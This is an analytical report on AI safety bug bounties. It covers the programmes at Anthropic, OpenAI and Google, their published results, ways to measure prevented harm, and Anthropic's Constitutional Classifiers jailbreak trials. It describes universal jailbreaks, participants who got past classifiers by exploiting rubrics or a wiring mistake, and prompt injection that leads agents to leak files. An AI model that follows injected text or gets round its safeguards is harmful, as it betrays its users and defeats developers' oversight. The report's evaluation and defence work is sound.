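# Measuring whether AI safety bug bounties reduce risk

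## What AI safety bug bounties are and what is known of their results

An AI safety bug bounty is a programme in which an AI developer pays outsiders for reporting ways to make its systems cause or assist harm. The idea comes from software security, where companies have long paid for reports of security flaws, such as a coding mistake that exposes users' data. The company announces which systems outsiders may test and what it will pay. Researchers look for flaws on their own time and are paid only if they find one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run security bounties, and each has added at least one for the behaviour of its AI systems. They have published very little about the results of these newer programmes.

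Participants in AI safety bug bounties usually attack safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use of a model. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers that block certain text, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work only for a particular question, but a universal jailbreak works across most questions in a harmful domain. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions and could use the same jailbreak for all of them.

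Other bounties cover agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by browsing, sending email or running code. The typical flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where the agent will read it and the agent follows that text instead of its user's instructions. This can cause harm even if the agent never gives a forbidden answer, for example by making it leak the user's files or do something the user never asked for.

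Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied safety bounties in the first half of 2023, bases its description of the bounty process on one from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for others. The developer first sets a scope and a budget. A researcher who finds a flaw then files a report that describes it, grades its severity and lists the steps to reproduce it. Staff triage the reports by sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate ones and judging how serious each is. Large numbers of AI-written reports have added to this work. The developer pays the researcher after confirming the flaw.

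Developers therefore pay for reports before fixing the issues, so the number of payouts shows how many reports were confirmed, not how many issues were fixed. This difference matters less in ordinary software, where an engineer can often correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to do less good than security bounties because developers cannot quickly fix issues with AI systems. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to send model safety issues through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

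### The programmes in late 2026

Anthropic pays bounties almost exclusively for universal jailbreaks. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes its standing programme, which offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, the system that screens text going into and out of Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers apply, and those accepted receive an invitation through HackerOne, a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. They also sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic alone decides how much to pay, on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are.

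Anthropic has raised the maximum reward twice while narrowing the subject. An earlier round, in August 2024, offered up to $15,000 and let participants attack an unreleased safeguard system; it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cybersecurity. A short round in May 2025 paid up to $25,000 and left out cybersecurity. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants into a continuing programme built around its new Claude Opus 4 model, according to an update to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The rise from $15,000 to $35,000 may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but the reward is a poor measure of difficulty because Anthropic also changed the target, the questions and the length of the programme.

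OpenAI's private biology bounty has a similar purpose to Anthropic's but stricter rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five questions and again offered $25,000 for the first success. In July 2026, OpenAI turned these campaigns into a continuing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and named GPT-5.6 as the model to attack once testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

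Reserving the prize for the first success makes it harder to learn from the results. The second researcher to break the safeguards may have found an entirely different weakness, but has less reason to report it because any award is discretionary. Anthropic's terms avoid this problem by offering payment for each novel jailbreak. OpenAI's July announcement omits the word "first", but it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

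OpenAI (2026) announced its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*. The program covers agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to bypass account controls, such as evading a ban. It also covers faults in connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging agents into other applications. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward at launch was $7,500. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported that this reward goes to severe, consistently reproducible issues whose finders also recommend a remedy.

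To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a prompt injection or data exfiltration attack must work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is far too demanding, because an attack that succeeds once can still do great damage. The post applies the 50% rule to every submission, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to those two kinds of attack. For other flaws, the programme's rules, as the post itself quotes them, ask for consistent reproduction but allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" of high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The objection still has force where the 50% rule does apply. With a 5% success rate, an attacker who can place text in front of ten thousand agents would compromise about 500 of them. The threshold makes triage easier and gives OpenAI's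 engineers an attack they can rerun after a change, but it also means that OpenAI learns less about rare failures.

In 2025, Google separated its AI bounty from an older programme on abuse and gave it clearer rules on scope and reward, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* (VRP stands for Vulnerability Reward Program). Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in a flagship product, where an attacker makes the AI system do something harmful, and that bonuses can bring the total to $30,000. The same article lists rewards of $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data and up to $5,000 for less serious problems, including model theft and help with phishing. Google does not pay for jailbreaks or hallucinations, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty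 With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

These programmes produce two kinds of information. Anthropic's bounty and OpenAI's biology bounty test a single barrier, the one between a user and dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic's aims include continuously assessing its safeguards and testing whether its monitoring detects attacks. A year without a payout could serve both aims, provided that capable people had spent the year trying. Google's programme and OpenAI's public one collect reports of product faults, most of which have an identifiable victim and might be fixable. If nobody reports anything, the developer gains very little. A study that found a large effect for one kind of programme would therefore provide almost no evidence about the other.

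Some harms are not covered by any of the four programmes. For instance, none advertises a reward for a jailbreak that makes a model assist with cyberattacks, although Anthropic paid for such findings in 2024. The forum post recommends that all three companies pay for demonstrations of serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It quotes OpenAI's explanation that its public programme excludes disallowed content because such issues are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That is a reason to doubt that a payment will lead to a fix, but a weaker reason for not wanting to know about the problem. OpenAI's own biology bounty suggests that the company does want to know when the stakes are high enough.

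Organizations other than the developers also pay people to attack AI models. In October 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched a contest offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A developer measuring what its own bounty adds will have to account for the flaws it learns about through such outside programs.

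### Published results

The most informative public figures are for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, and they are very small. A few days after the March launch, Quinn (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*) found that the programme's page on Bugcrowd, its host platform, listed two rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payout of $500. The forum post later reported six, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. The programme's minimum reward is $250, so every reward in those three months must have been that amount. If the first two findings earned $500 each and the other four earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in all.

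How low a count of six is depends on when the programme began, and the sources conflict. The forum post dates the start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the programme. The post lists the GPT-5.5 biology bounty at its old reward of $25,000, so it was probably written between late April and early July 2026. Six findings by then would be two to six a month counting from the March announcement, or about one every two months counting from July 2025. The announcement is the better source for when the public programme began. However, OpenAI gave two rewards within days of opening it, which is fast for any triage team, so it may have run the programme privately before March or transferred reports from its security bounty. Calculating a reliable rate would require the date of each report from OpenAI.

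By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the March launch, or nearly twelve a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Typical payouts differed less between the two programmes. Quinn gives a recent average of $590.95 for security findings, although the advertised maximum was $100,000. The gap in what OpenAI offers has since widened. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average, and that an exceptional critical finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses. Pogorelec mentions no change to the safety programme.

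*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* offers three explanations for the low count. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, which its author thinks most likely. Too few people may know of the programme or bother with it. Or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money, which outsiders cannot test because the company does not publish which reports it rejected and why. Another possibility is that OpenAI's two triage teams pass reports between the safety and security programmes, so some flaws in agents may be counted among the hundreds of security findings. The count of six fits all of these explanations. If the systems are robust, the bounty provides reassurance for little money, but it provides none if nobody attempts it. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing at least how many people tried, for how long, and what they submitted.

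Google's figures look better but are no more informative. Its first live hacking event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or more than $5,000 per report filed. Expert Insights puts Google's total payments for AI flaws at over $430,000 around the time the dedicated programme opened. If that total includes Tokyo, a single invitation-only event accounts for nearly all of it. Because such an event brings selected experts together for a short time, its results don't show what a standing public offer would attract.

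Less is public about the results of the biology bounties. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on its programme page how many universal jailbreaks it has paid for, though Anthropic has published red-teaming trials that measured the effort needed to break its classifiers.

One older result is discouraging. In 2022 OpenAI held a contest for feedback on problematic outputs from ChatGPT, with 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models, and received 1,500 entries. A researcher who spoke to Rethink Priorities felt that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, although some added examples of known types of problem, and that internal red-teaming (attacks by the company's own testers) and independent audits had been more useful. The researcher blamed mistakes in the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples of one specific issue. This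 is one person's impression of an early contest with small prizes, but unlike the payout counts, it compares a bounty with the developer's other ways of finding flaws.

### The case for a trial

The forum post's last recommendation is that AI labs study how much their safety bounties help, "as it may turn out this all makes negligible difference". For now only the labs could do this, because they hold the rejected reports, the records of what their own testers had already found, and the history of what they changed afterwards.

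In 2023, Rethink Priorities cautiously concluded that safety bounties were worth trialling, at a cost of $50,000 to $500,000 and one to six months of full-time work per programme. From interviews with people who stress-test AI systems, it concluded that any single report was unlikely to make a system safer, but that many reports would show developers which kinds of attack were most common. It also hoped that bounties would bring new talent into the field, give policymakers vivid examples of failure, and provide a check on salaried testers who might go easy on their employer. It preferred a design in which an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous behaviour and pay members of the public prizes of up to $1 million for eliciting it. In the existing bounties at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer defines the behaviour and pays the prizes.

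Rethink Priorities based its case for safety bounties mostly on evidence from ordinary security bounties. More companies were adopting them, and the 22 most successful researchers on HackerOne had each earned over $1 million. Companies' continued spending suggests that they benefit from bounties, but it doesn't show how many attacks the bounties prevent. Rethink Priorities was unsure that safety bounties would remain worthwhile as models became more capable, because participants would be producing more dangerous outputs and might leak sensitive details. It recommended that organisers review those risks every year, and it favoured trials partly because organisers could pause them as soon as problems appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved from short campaigns to ongoing programmes.

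## Defining the effect and choosing outcome measures

Before choosing a measure, a developer has to decide which purpose of its bounty it is testing. Anthropic lists four for its programme: finding universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, assessing its safeguards continuously, testing whether its monitoring detects attacks, and giving people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that already circulate in public. A bounty can serve one purpose well and the others badly, so a single score would be hard to interpret.

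If a bounty is meant to find and fix universal jailbreaks, the developer should count the ones it would otherwise have missed and check that its fixes work. If the bounty is meant for continuous assessment, the number of jailbreaks matters less than the effort each one took, so the developer has to record the hours all participants spent, including those who found nothing.

To test its monitoring, a developer should measure the share of successful attacks that the monitoring flagged before participants reported them. Participants in Anthropic's programme attack a separate copy of the model, and the test is too easy if the staff monitoring it know that every user is an attacker. It would be fairer to mix participants' traffic with ordinary traffic and not tell the staff which accounts belong to participants. The developer should also search its logs for successful attacks that nobody reported,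 since these may differ from the ones participants chose to submit.

To assess the reporting channel, the developer could collect jailbreaks from public forums and measure what share were also reported through the bounty, and how many days after they appeared on the forums. Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak be novel may discourage people from reporting these jailbreaks, because one found on a public forum might not count as novel.

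### From a payment to a prevented harm

Finding and fixing flaws is the purpose with the most direct claim to reduce risk, but a lot has to go right between the payment and the harm. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, make the central point for web browsers: the value of a report depends on how likely attackers were to exploit the flaw before somebody well-meaning reported it. Counting reports or grading their severity leaves this out. With an AI safeguard, one also has to ask whether the fix works and whether the attacker could simply have done something else. The effect of a bounty is then a sum over the distinct flaws it finds:

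Effect = Σ (A × F × U × R × H) − C

- A is the chance that nothing else would have fixed the flaw within the comparison period, which might be a year or the remaining life of the model.
- F is the chance that the fix holds, including against fresh variants of the attack.
- U is the chance that a malicious user would have used the flaw in the time gained, which runs from the fix to the end of the comparison period.
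- R is the chance that this user had no other route to the same harm, such as another jailbreak or another company's model.
- H is the harm the user would have done.
- C is the harm that the programme itself causes.

Each probability is calculated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. This version gives no credit for a flaw that the developer's own testers would have fixed three months later, even though the bounty reduced risk during those months. A developer that can tell when its testers would have fixed such flaws could give partial credit.

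In a hypothetical bounty programme, a developer spends $600,000 in one year, counting rewards, staff time and fees, and receives 300 reports. Triage staff judge 24 of them valid. Some of the 24 describe the same weakness, leaving 15 distinct flaws.

If A, F, U and R are each one half for every flaw, the programme prevents 15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.94, harmful incidents a year. If attackers nearly always have another route, so that R is one in a thousand and the other three chances are still one half, it prevents about 0.0019 incidents a year, or one every 530 years. Finding twice as many flaws would only raise that to one every 270 years. The result is the same if the fixes almost never hold, or if almost no malicious user would have come across the flaws. Rough estimates of all the factors are therefore better than a precise estimate of one, and a developer that finds one factor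 to be practically zero doesn't need to estimate the rest.

If H is very large, as in a pandemic, preventing one incident in 530 years might still be valuable, which is a reason for developers to concentrate their jailbreak bounties on biology. But this argument holds only if the small factor is one in a thousand rather than one in a million, and a year of bounty data will rarely distinguish the two.

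The developer should also multiply the factors for each flaw before adding the results, because flaws with a high U tend to have a low A. An easy flaw is likely to attract malicious users, but the developer's own testers would probably have found it too. If one easy flaw has an A of 0.1 and a U of 0.5, and one hard flaw has an A of 0.9 and a U of 0.01, this method gives 0.059. Multiplying the average A by the average U and then by two flaws gives 0.255, more than four times as much. Multiplying summary figures such as "half the flaws were additional" and "a quarter were likely to be used" makes the same mistake.

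C includes the harm done when a participant leaks a working jailbreak or the dangerous answers it produced. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* adds a less obvious harm. Some participants would have probed the models anyway and published what they found, and a bounty that requires secrecy pays them not to publish. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has resolved them. Secrecy also keeps attacks away from malicious users, so its net effect could be good or bad. C also includes harm from fixes, such as when a classifier blocks a jailbreak along with half of all legitimate biology questions.

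The formula leaves out benefits that don't come from fixing a particular flaw. The most important is probably that developers make better decisions about release. Anthropic occasionally runs targeted bounties on classifiers that it hopes to launch later, and if it held back a weak classifier because of a bad result, that could matter more than any single fix. To measure this benefit, the developer would write down in advance which result would delay the launch, and afterwards record what it did. If no result would have changed the decision, the information was worthless for that purpose. Anthropic's terms also let it use everything participants submit for safety research and model development, so a report could improve later safeguards even if the original fix fails. The formula also omits the new talent and vivid examples that Rethink Priorities hoped for. A developer can claim any of these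 benefits, but should measure each separately and not use them to excuse a low result from the formula.

### Few flaws or many

R depends heavily on how many flaws there are. Schneier (2014) made this argument about ordinary software in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, which discusses whether the US government should keep the flaws it finds secret. If flaws are sparse, fixing one deprives attackers of something hard to replace. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, in which case the United States and China will mostly find different ones, as he wrote in a passage quoted by Lawfare. According to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government*, the security expert Dan Geer said that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value".

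The effect of 15 fixes also depends on how many flaws the safeguard has. If an attacker needs only one flaw and has an independent 5% chance of finding each, they succeed 64% of the time against a safeguard with 20 flaws. If the invented programme fixes 15 of those flaws and all the fixes hold, the attacker's success rate falls to 23%. Against a safeguard with 200 flaws, the attacker succeeds more than 99.99% of the time both before and after the 15 fixes.

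A is also misleading on its own when flaws are plentiful. Two teams will then rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything a bounty turns up will be new to the developer. The bounty would score well on A but barely hinder misuse. A high share of additional flaws is good news only if there is also evidence that the flaws are running out.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the supply runs down even in ordinary software. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that the search was worth the effort. Announcing a fix has a price, because attackers learn where to look while many users have yet to install it. Call the cost of the resulting attacks the public cost. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all, but there is some chance, p, that a malicious person will rediscover the flaw. In that case a small group exploits it in secret for a while,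 at a private cost, and the public cost follows once the secret is out. Announcing the flaw therefore reduces the expected harm only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If p is 10%, the private cost would have to be more than nine times the public cost. Rescorla thought the private cost was unlikely to be even a tenth of the public cost.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. The longer version of his paper covers Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and his regressions showed no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, the rate clearly declined only for those from 1999. He concluded that the supply might be effectively endless, which would put p close to zero. But he had only 39 to 111 flaws per system, and acknowledged that better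 data might reveal an effect his study was too weak to detect.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with more careful data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritised security. They traced each flaw to the version of the code that introduced it, information that Rescorla's database did not reliably record. Of the flaws present at the start of the seven-and-a-half-year study period, people reported 58 in the first half and 28 in the second. The best-fitting model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end. Progress was slow, as the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. The density of remaining flaws fell overall in both, although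 new code was not reliably safer than older code.

Ozment and Schechter have better evidence than Rescorla on the narrow question of whether a supply of flaws can run down, but none of them knew how hard people were looking. Fewer reports in the later years could mean that OpenBSD had fewer flaws left or that fewer people were interested in finding them. Ozment and Schechter also had to decide when to count several related reports as one flaw, and they warn that some of their grouping may have made the decline look faster than it was.

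Another dispute was over how often different people find the same flaw. A critic on a mailing list said that experience showed this to be common, but Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Atefi and colleagues have since found that, in the stable releases that ordinary users run, 8.63% of the flaws in Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and 9.27% of those in Firefox were independently reported by more than one person. These figures understate how often people would rediscover a flaw if nobody fixed it, because the developers patched flaws after about two and a half months on average. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* reports an estimate by the think tank RAND that outsiders discover 5.7% of secret flaws in a year.

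Atefi and colleagues also found that repeat discoveries cluster soon after the first report and then tail off slowly. They infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. So a product can have few easy flaws and many hard ones. A bounty that removes the easy flaws could stop casual attackers while leaving experts as capable as before. The developer should therefore estimate U and R separately for each kind of attacker it worries about.

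The number of flaws that can be found also depends on who is searching. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, including most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Estimates of how many flaws remain can go out of date when search tools improve, even if the software stays the same.

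Bounties on AI safeguards avoid part of Rescorla's objection. A company that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguard for everyone at once and doesn't have to announce what it fixed. Rescorla noted that fixing flaws privately might make the search for them worthwhile. He also exempted research into new classes of flaw, and a novel universal jailbreak may be closer to a new class than to another instance of a known one.

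Still, the encouraging result from OpenBSD may not carry over to AI models. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter examined had not changed since the first, so old fixes stayed useful. AI developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within a few months. If each new model brings its own flaws, new ones will appear before anyone can find all the old ones. There seems to be no published count of jailbreaks over time comparable to the OpenBSD data. A developer could build one by recording how much effort it took to find each distinct new flaw and by trying old jailbreaks on each new model.

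### Choosing measures

The easiest figures to collect are the furthest from prevented harm. This table runs from weak measures to strong ones.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Public interest and the workload for triage staff | Publicity and AI-written submissions raise it without any new finding |
| Payouts | How many reports the developer confirmed and chose to reward | The developer can change it by altering the scope, the reward or the treatment of duplicates |
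| Distinct flaws | How many separate weaknesses participants found | It depends on the grouping rule; participants may split one finding into several reports; trivial flaws count as much as dangerous ones |
| Additional flaws | What the developer's other methods would have missed in the comparison period | It rises if the developer neglects its own testing, and it is high wherever flaws are plentiful |
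| Durable fixes | How many flaws stay closed when testers try fresh variants | Weak testers make every fix look durable, and so does a fix that blocks harmless requests as well |
| Effort needed to break in | How hard the safeguard is to defeat by any route the testers can find | Testers may have less skill or time than real attackers, and the developer can choose undemanding testers |
| Misuse | How often real users get harmful help or do harm | It is rare and partly hidden; better detection can look like more misuse, and a fall may have nothing to do with the bounty |

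A press release for the invented programme could truthfully announce 300 reports, although they describe only 15 distinct flaws. Even the count of 15 depends on which reports are judged to describe the same flaw. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one if they were identified within a few days of each other. For safeguards, a more useful rule might be that two reports describe the same flaw if a single fix would block both. But a developer that prefers broad fixes would then count fewer flaws than one that patches narrowly, even if both received identical reports. The developer should therefore write down its rule before opening the bounty, have two people group the reports separately, and publish how much they disagreed.

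Grading flaws by severity helps, but severity is a poor guide to what attackers will do. Atefi and colleagues compared the Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited with those that outside researchers had reported. Of the exploited flaws, 62.5% had the highest severity grade, compared with 25.8% of the reported ones. In Chromium, every flaw known to attackers affected the stable releases, compared with 78.9% of those reported by outsiders. They warn that these comparisons rest on few cases. The developer should still record, for each flaw, whether known malicious users of its system attempt anything similar and how much harm they would cause if they succeeded.

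The same data are a poor source for a value of U. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium, against 25,358 valid reports, and 18 in Firefox, against 6,066, so both rates are below 0.3%. These counts miss any exploitation that nobody noticed. They are also low partly because developers fixed many flaws before attackers could use them, a benefit that U is supposed to help measure. U will probably be the factor with the weakest evidence, so a range from pessimistic to optimistic would represent it more honestly than a single figure.

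For a bounty meant to reduce risk by fixing flaws, the best main measure is the number of additional flaws with durable fixes. This covers A and F, and a developer can estimate it within a year. It does not cover abundance, so the developer also needs to measure the effort required to break in with and without the bounty's fixes. If a skilled team needs just as long to break in after 15 fixes, attackers probably have plenty of other routes, and the number of fixes is a poor guide to risk. Misuse is closest to the outcome that matters, but it is so rare that a year of data is likely to reveal only a large change. The developer should choose its main measure before the first report arrives, so that it cannot pick whichever figure looks best.

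## Measuring how much effort it takes to break the safeguards

A bounty can measure how hard a safeguard is to break even if none of its reports leads to a fix. The developer sets outsiders a fixed task, records how long they work on it and counts how many succeed. If the developer repeats this for each new system and outsiders find fewer serious flaws per hour or per thousand queries over time, that suggests its safeguards are getting stronger.

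A developer can compare how much effort it takes to break different systems only if the questions, pass mark, reward and feedback stay the same, because changing any of these also changes how soon participants succeed. The systems should also refuse a similar share of harmless requests, since almost any safeguard is hard to break if it blocks half of all requests. The developer can't control whether participants improve with practice or get better tools. To correct for this, it could keep an unchanged copy of an older system, isolated from its live products, and randomly assign participants in each round to the old system or the new one. If participants break the old system twice as fast as they did a year earlier, they have become better at breaking safeguards, and the developer can account for that when judging the new system.

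### Anthropic's first trial

The bounty round that Anthropic announced in August 2024 is the best-documented attempt to measure how much effort it takes to break safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and that Anthropic invited 405 participants, mostly by having a Claude model score the applications for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 depending on how many they got. An answer passed if its score on a rubric was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the trial, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their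 answers had passed.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants filed 113 reports, of which 85 remained after the researchers removed those that were inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. Nine reports passed more than six of the ten questions, but none passed all of them. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant got more than six answers, even across all of their reports combined. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

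The count of zero leaves out one report that did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because they traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers to the model. This makes sense if the aim is to test the classifiers, but somebody misusing the model would not care which part had failed, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures are legitimate vulnerabilities. The trial arguably found one universal jailbreak in the system as a whole.

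The safeguard was also too strict to release, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The trial therefore showed only that a very cautious system was hard to break. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a developer could make its safeguards look much stronger or weaker by swapping a few questions. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading rubric, and many of their high-scoring answers would have been of little practical use.

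Sharma and colleagues estimated how long people had worked by dividing the usage logs into equal blocks of time. They counted a participant as working throughout any block in which that person sent at least one query. Longer blocks give a higher total because each isolated query counts for more time. To choose the length, the researchers surveyed participants during the trial about the hours they had worked, paying $50 for each response regardless of the answer. They picked the length that best matched the total hours reported by the 69 people who replied and applied it to everyone, which gave an estimate of 4,720 hours.

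The estimate of total hours is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The researchers first calculated a range using a bootstrap, which means repeating the calculation on many random samples of the survey respondents. They tested this range by repeatedly fitting the method to 45 respondents and checking it against the other 24. The range was much too narrow, so they widened it to include almost the entire spread of bootstrap results, which was necessary to capture the true total 90% of the time. Excluding queries that looked automated changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. A bigger worry is that respondents may have overstated how long they worked, which would make the estimate too high.

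### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a different version of the safeguard. Participants had a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, while the other two had needed several different jailbreaks. It paid the four a total of $55,000, which included the two advertised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 and another $25,000 for the two who had won neither.

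The number of people who took part is less clear. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 participants, and Anthropic's post mentions 339 "jailbreakers" attempting to break the system. But a chart in the same post shows that 339 users passed the first question, and Anthropic's safeguards report also describes the 339 as people who got past the classifiers on that question. It is very unlikely that everyone who tried passed the first question, so 339 is almost certainly the number who passed it, and the number who tried is larger and unpublished. Four out of 339 is a success rate of 1.2% among people who had already passed the first question, and the rate among everyone who tried must be lower.

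Anthropic estimates that each of the four full passes took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. That average covers only the participants who succeeded, and they account for about 200 of the roughly 3,700 hours that Anthropic estimates people spent on the challenge. Counting everyone's time, there was one full pass per 925 hours and one undisputed universal jailbreak in 3,700. The one-week limit also lowers the average, because someone who needed 150 hours could hardly have finished. So 50 hours is a reasonable guess at how long a skilled and fairly lucky attacker needed, but not at how long a typical participant would need.

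Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants had a grader, while somebody trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it. Anthropic reports that participants went through at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question, and that the eighth took at least three hours of work even for people who had passed the other seven. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to attacks. This made the safeguard easier to break, but it also made participants' efforts easier to compare because they all attacked the same classifiers. The reward did change during the week, since Anthropic only announced the prizes on the third day.

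These two trials don't show that the safeguards got weaker between them, because the classifiers, questions, participants and rules were all different. Even without those differences, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could easily come from equally strong systems.

### Flaws per thousand queries

Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used the bounty to compare four versions of the classifiers more systematically. The researchers defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions, and calculated how many were found per query participants sent. Anthropic's earlier trials counted only complete success, so this lower bar gives more events to compare. The last column of the table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts on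 the assumption that high-risk vulnerabilities turn up at a constant rate.

| System | High-risk flaws | Queries | Flaws per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads each answer alongside its question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
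| Production system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from each system to the next, but all four intervals overlap. If the production system were as weak as the oldest one, participants would have found 3.7 flaws in it on average. They found one, compared with 13 in the oldest system, and a split at least that uneven would have a 15% probability. Pooling the three newer systems, which had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in 22. The newer designs are probably harder to break than the old one, but the order among them is uncertain.

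The researchers also changed the conditions partway through. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower attacks. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The higher rewards and practice material should have helped participants find flaws, so the newer systems may be stronger than their rates indicate. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rates.

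Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants were using their free access for ordinary work. This filter is a problem because it depends on the safeguard it is supposed to help measure. If a new classifier refuses more harmless requests, more ordinary users pass the 5% mark, so the number of counted queries rises and the discovery rate falls, even if the safeguards are no harder to break. The filter can also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggers a refusal. A safer rule would identify attackers using something the classifier can't affect, such as staff review of a random sample of each person's queries.

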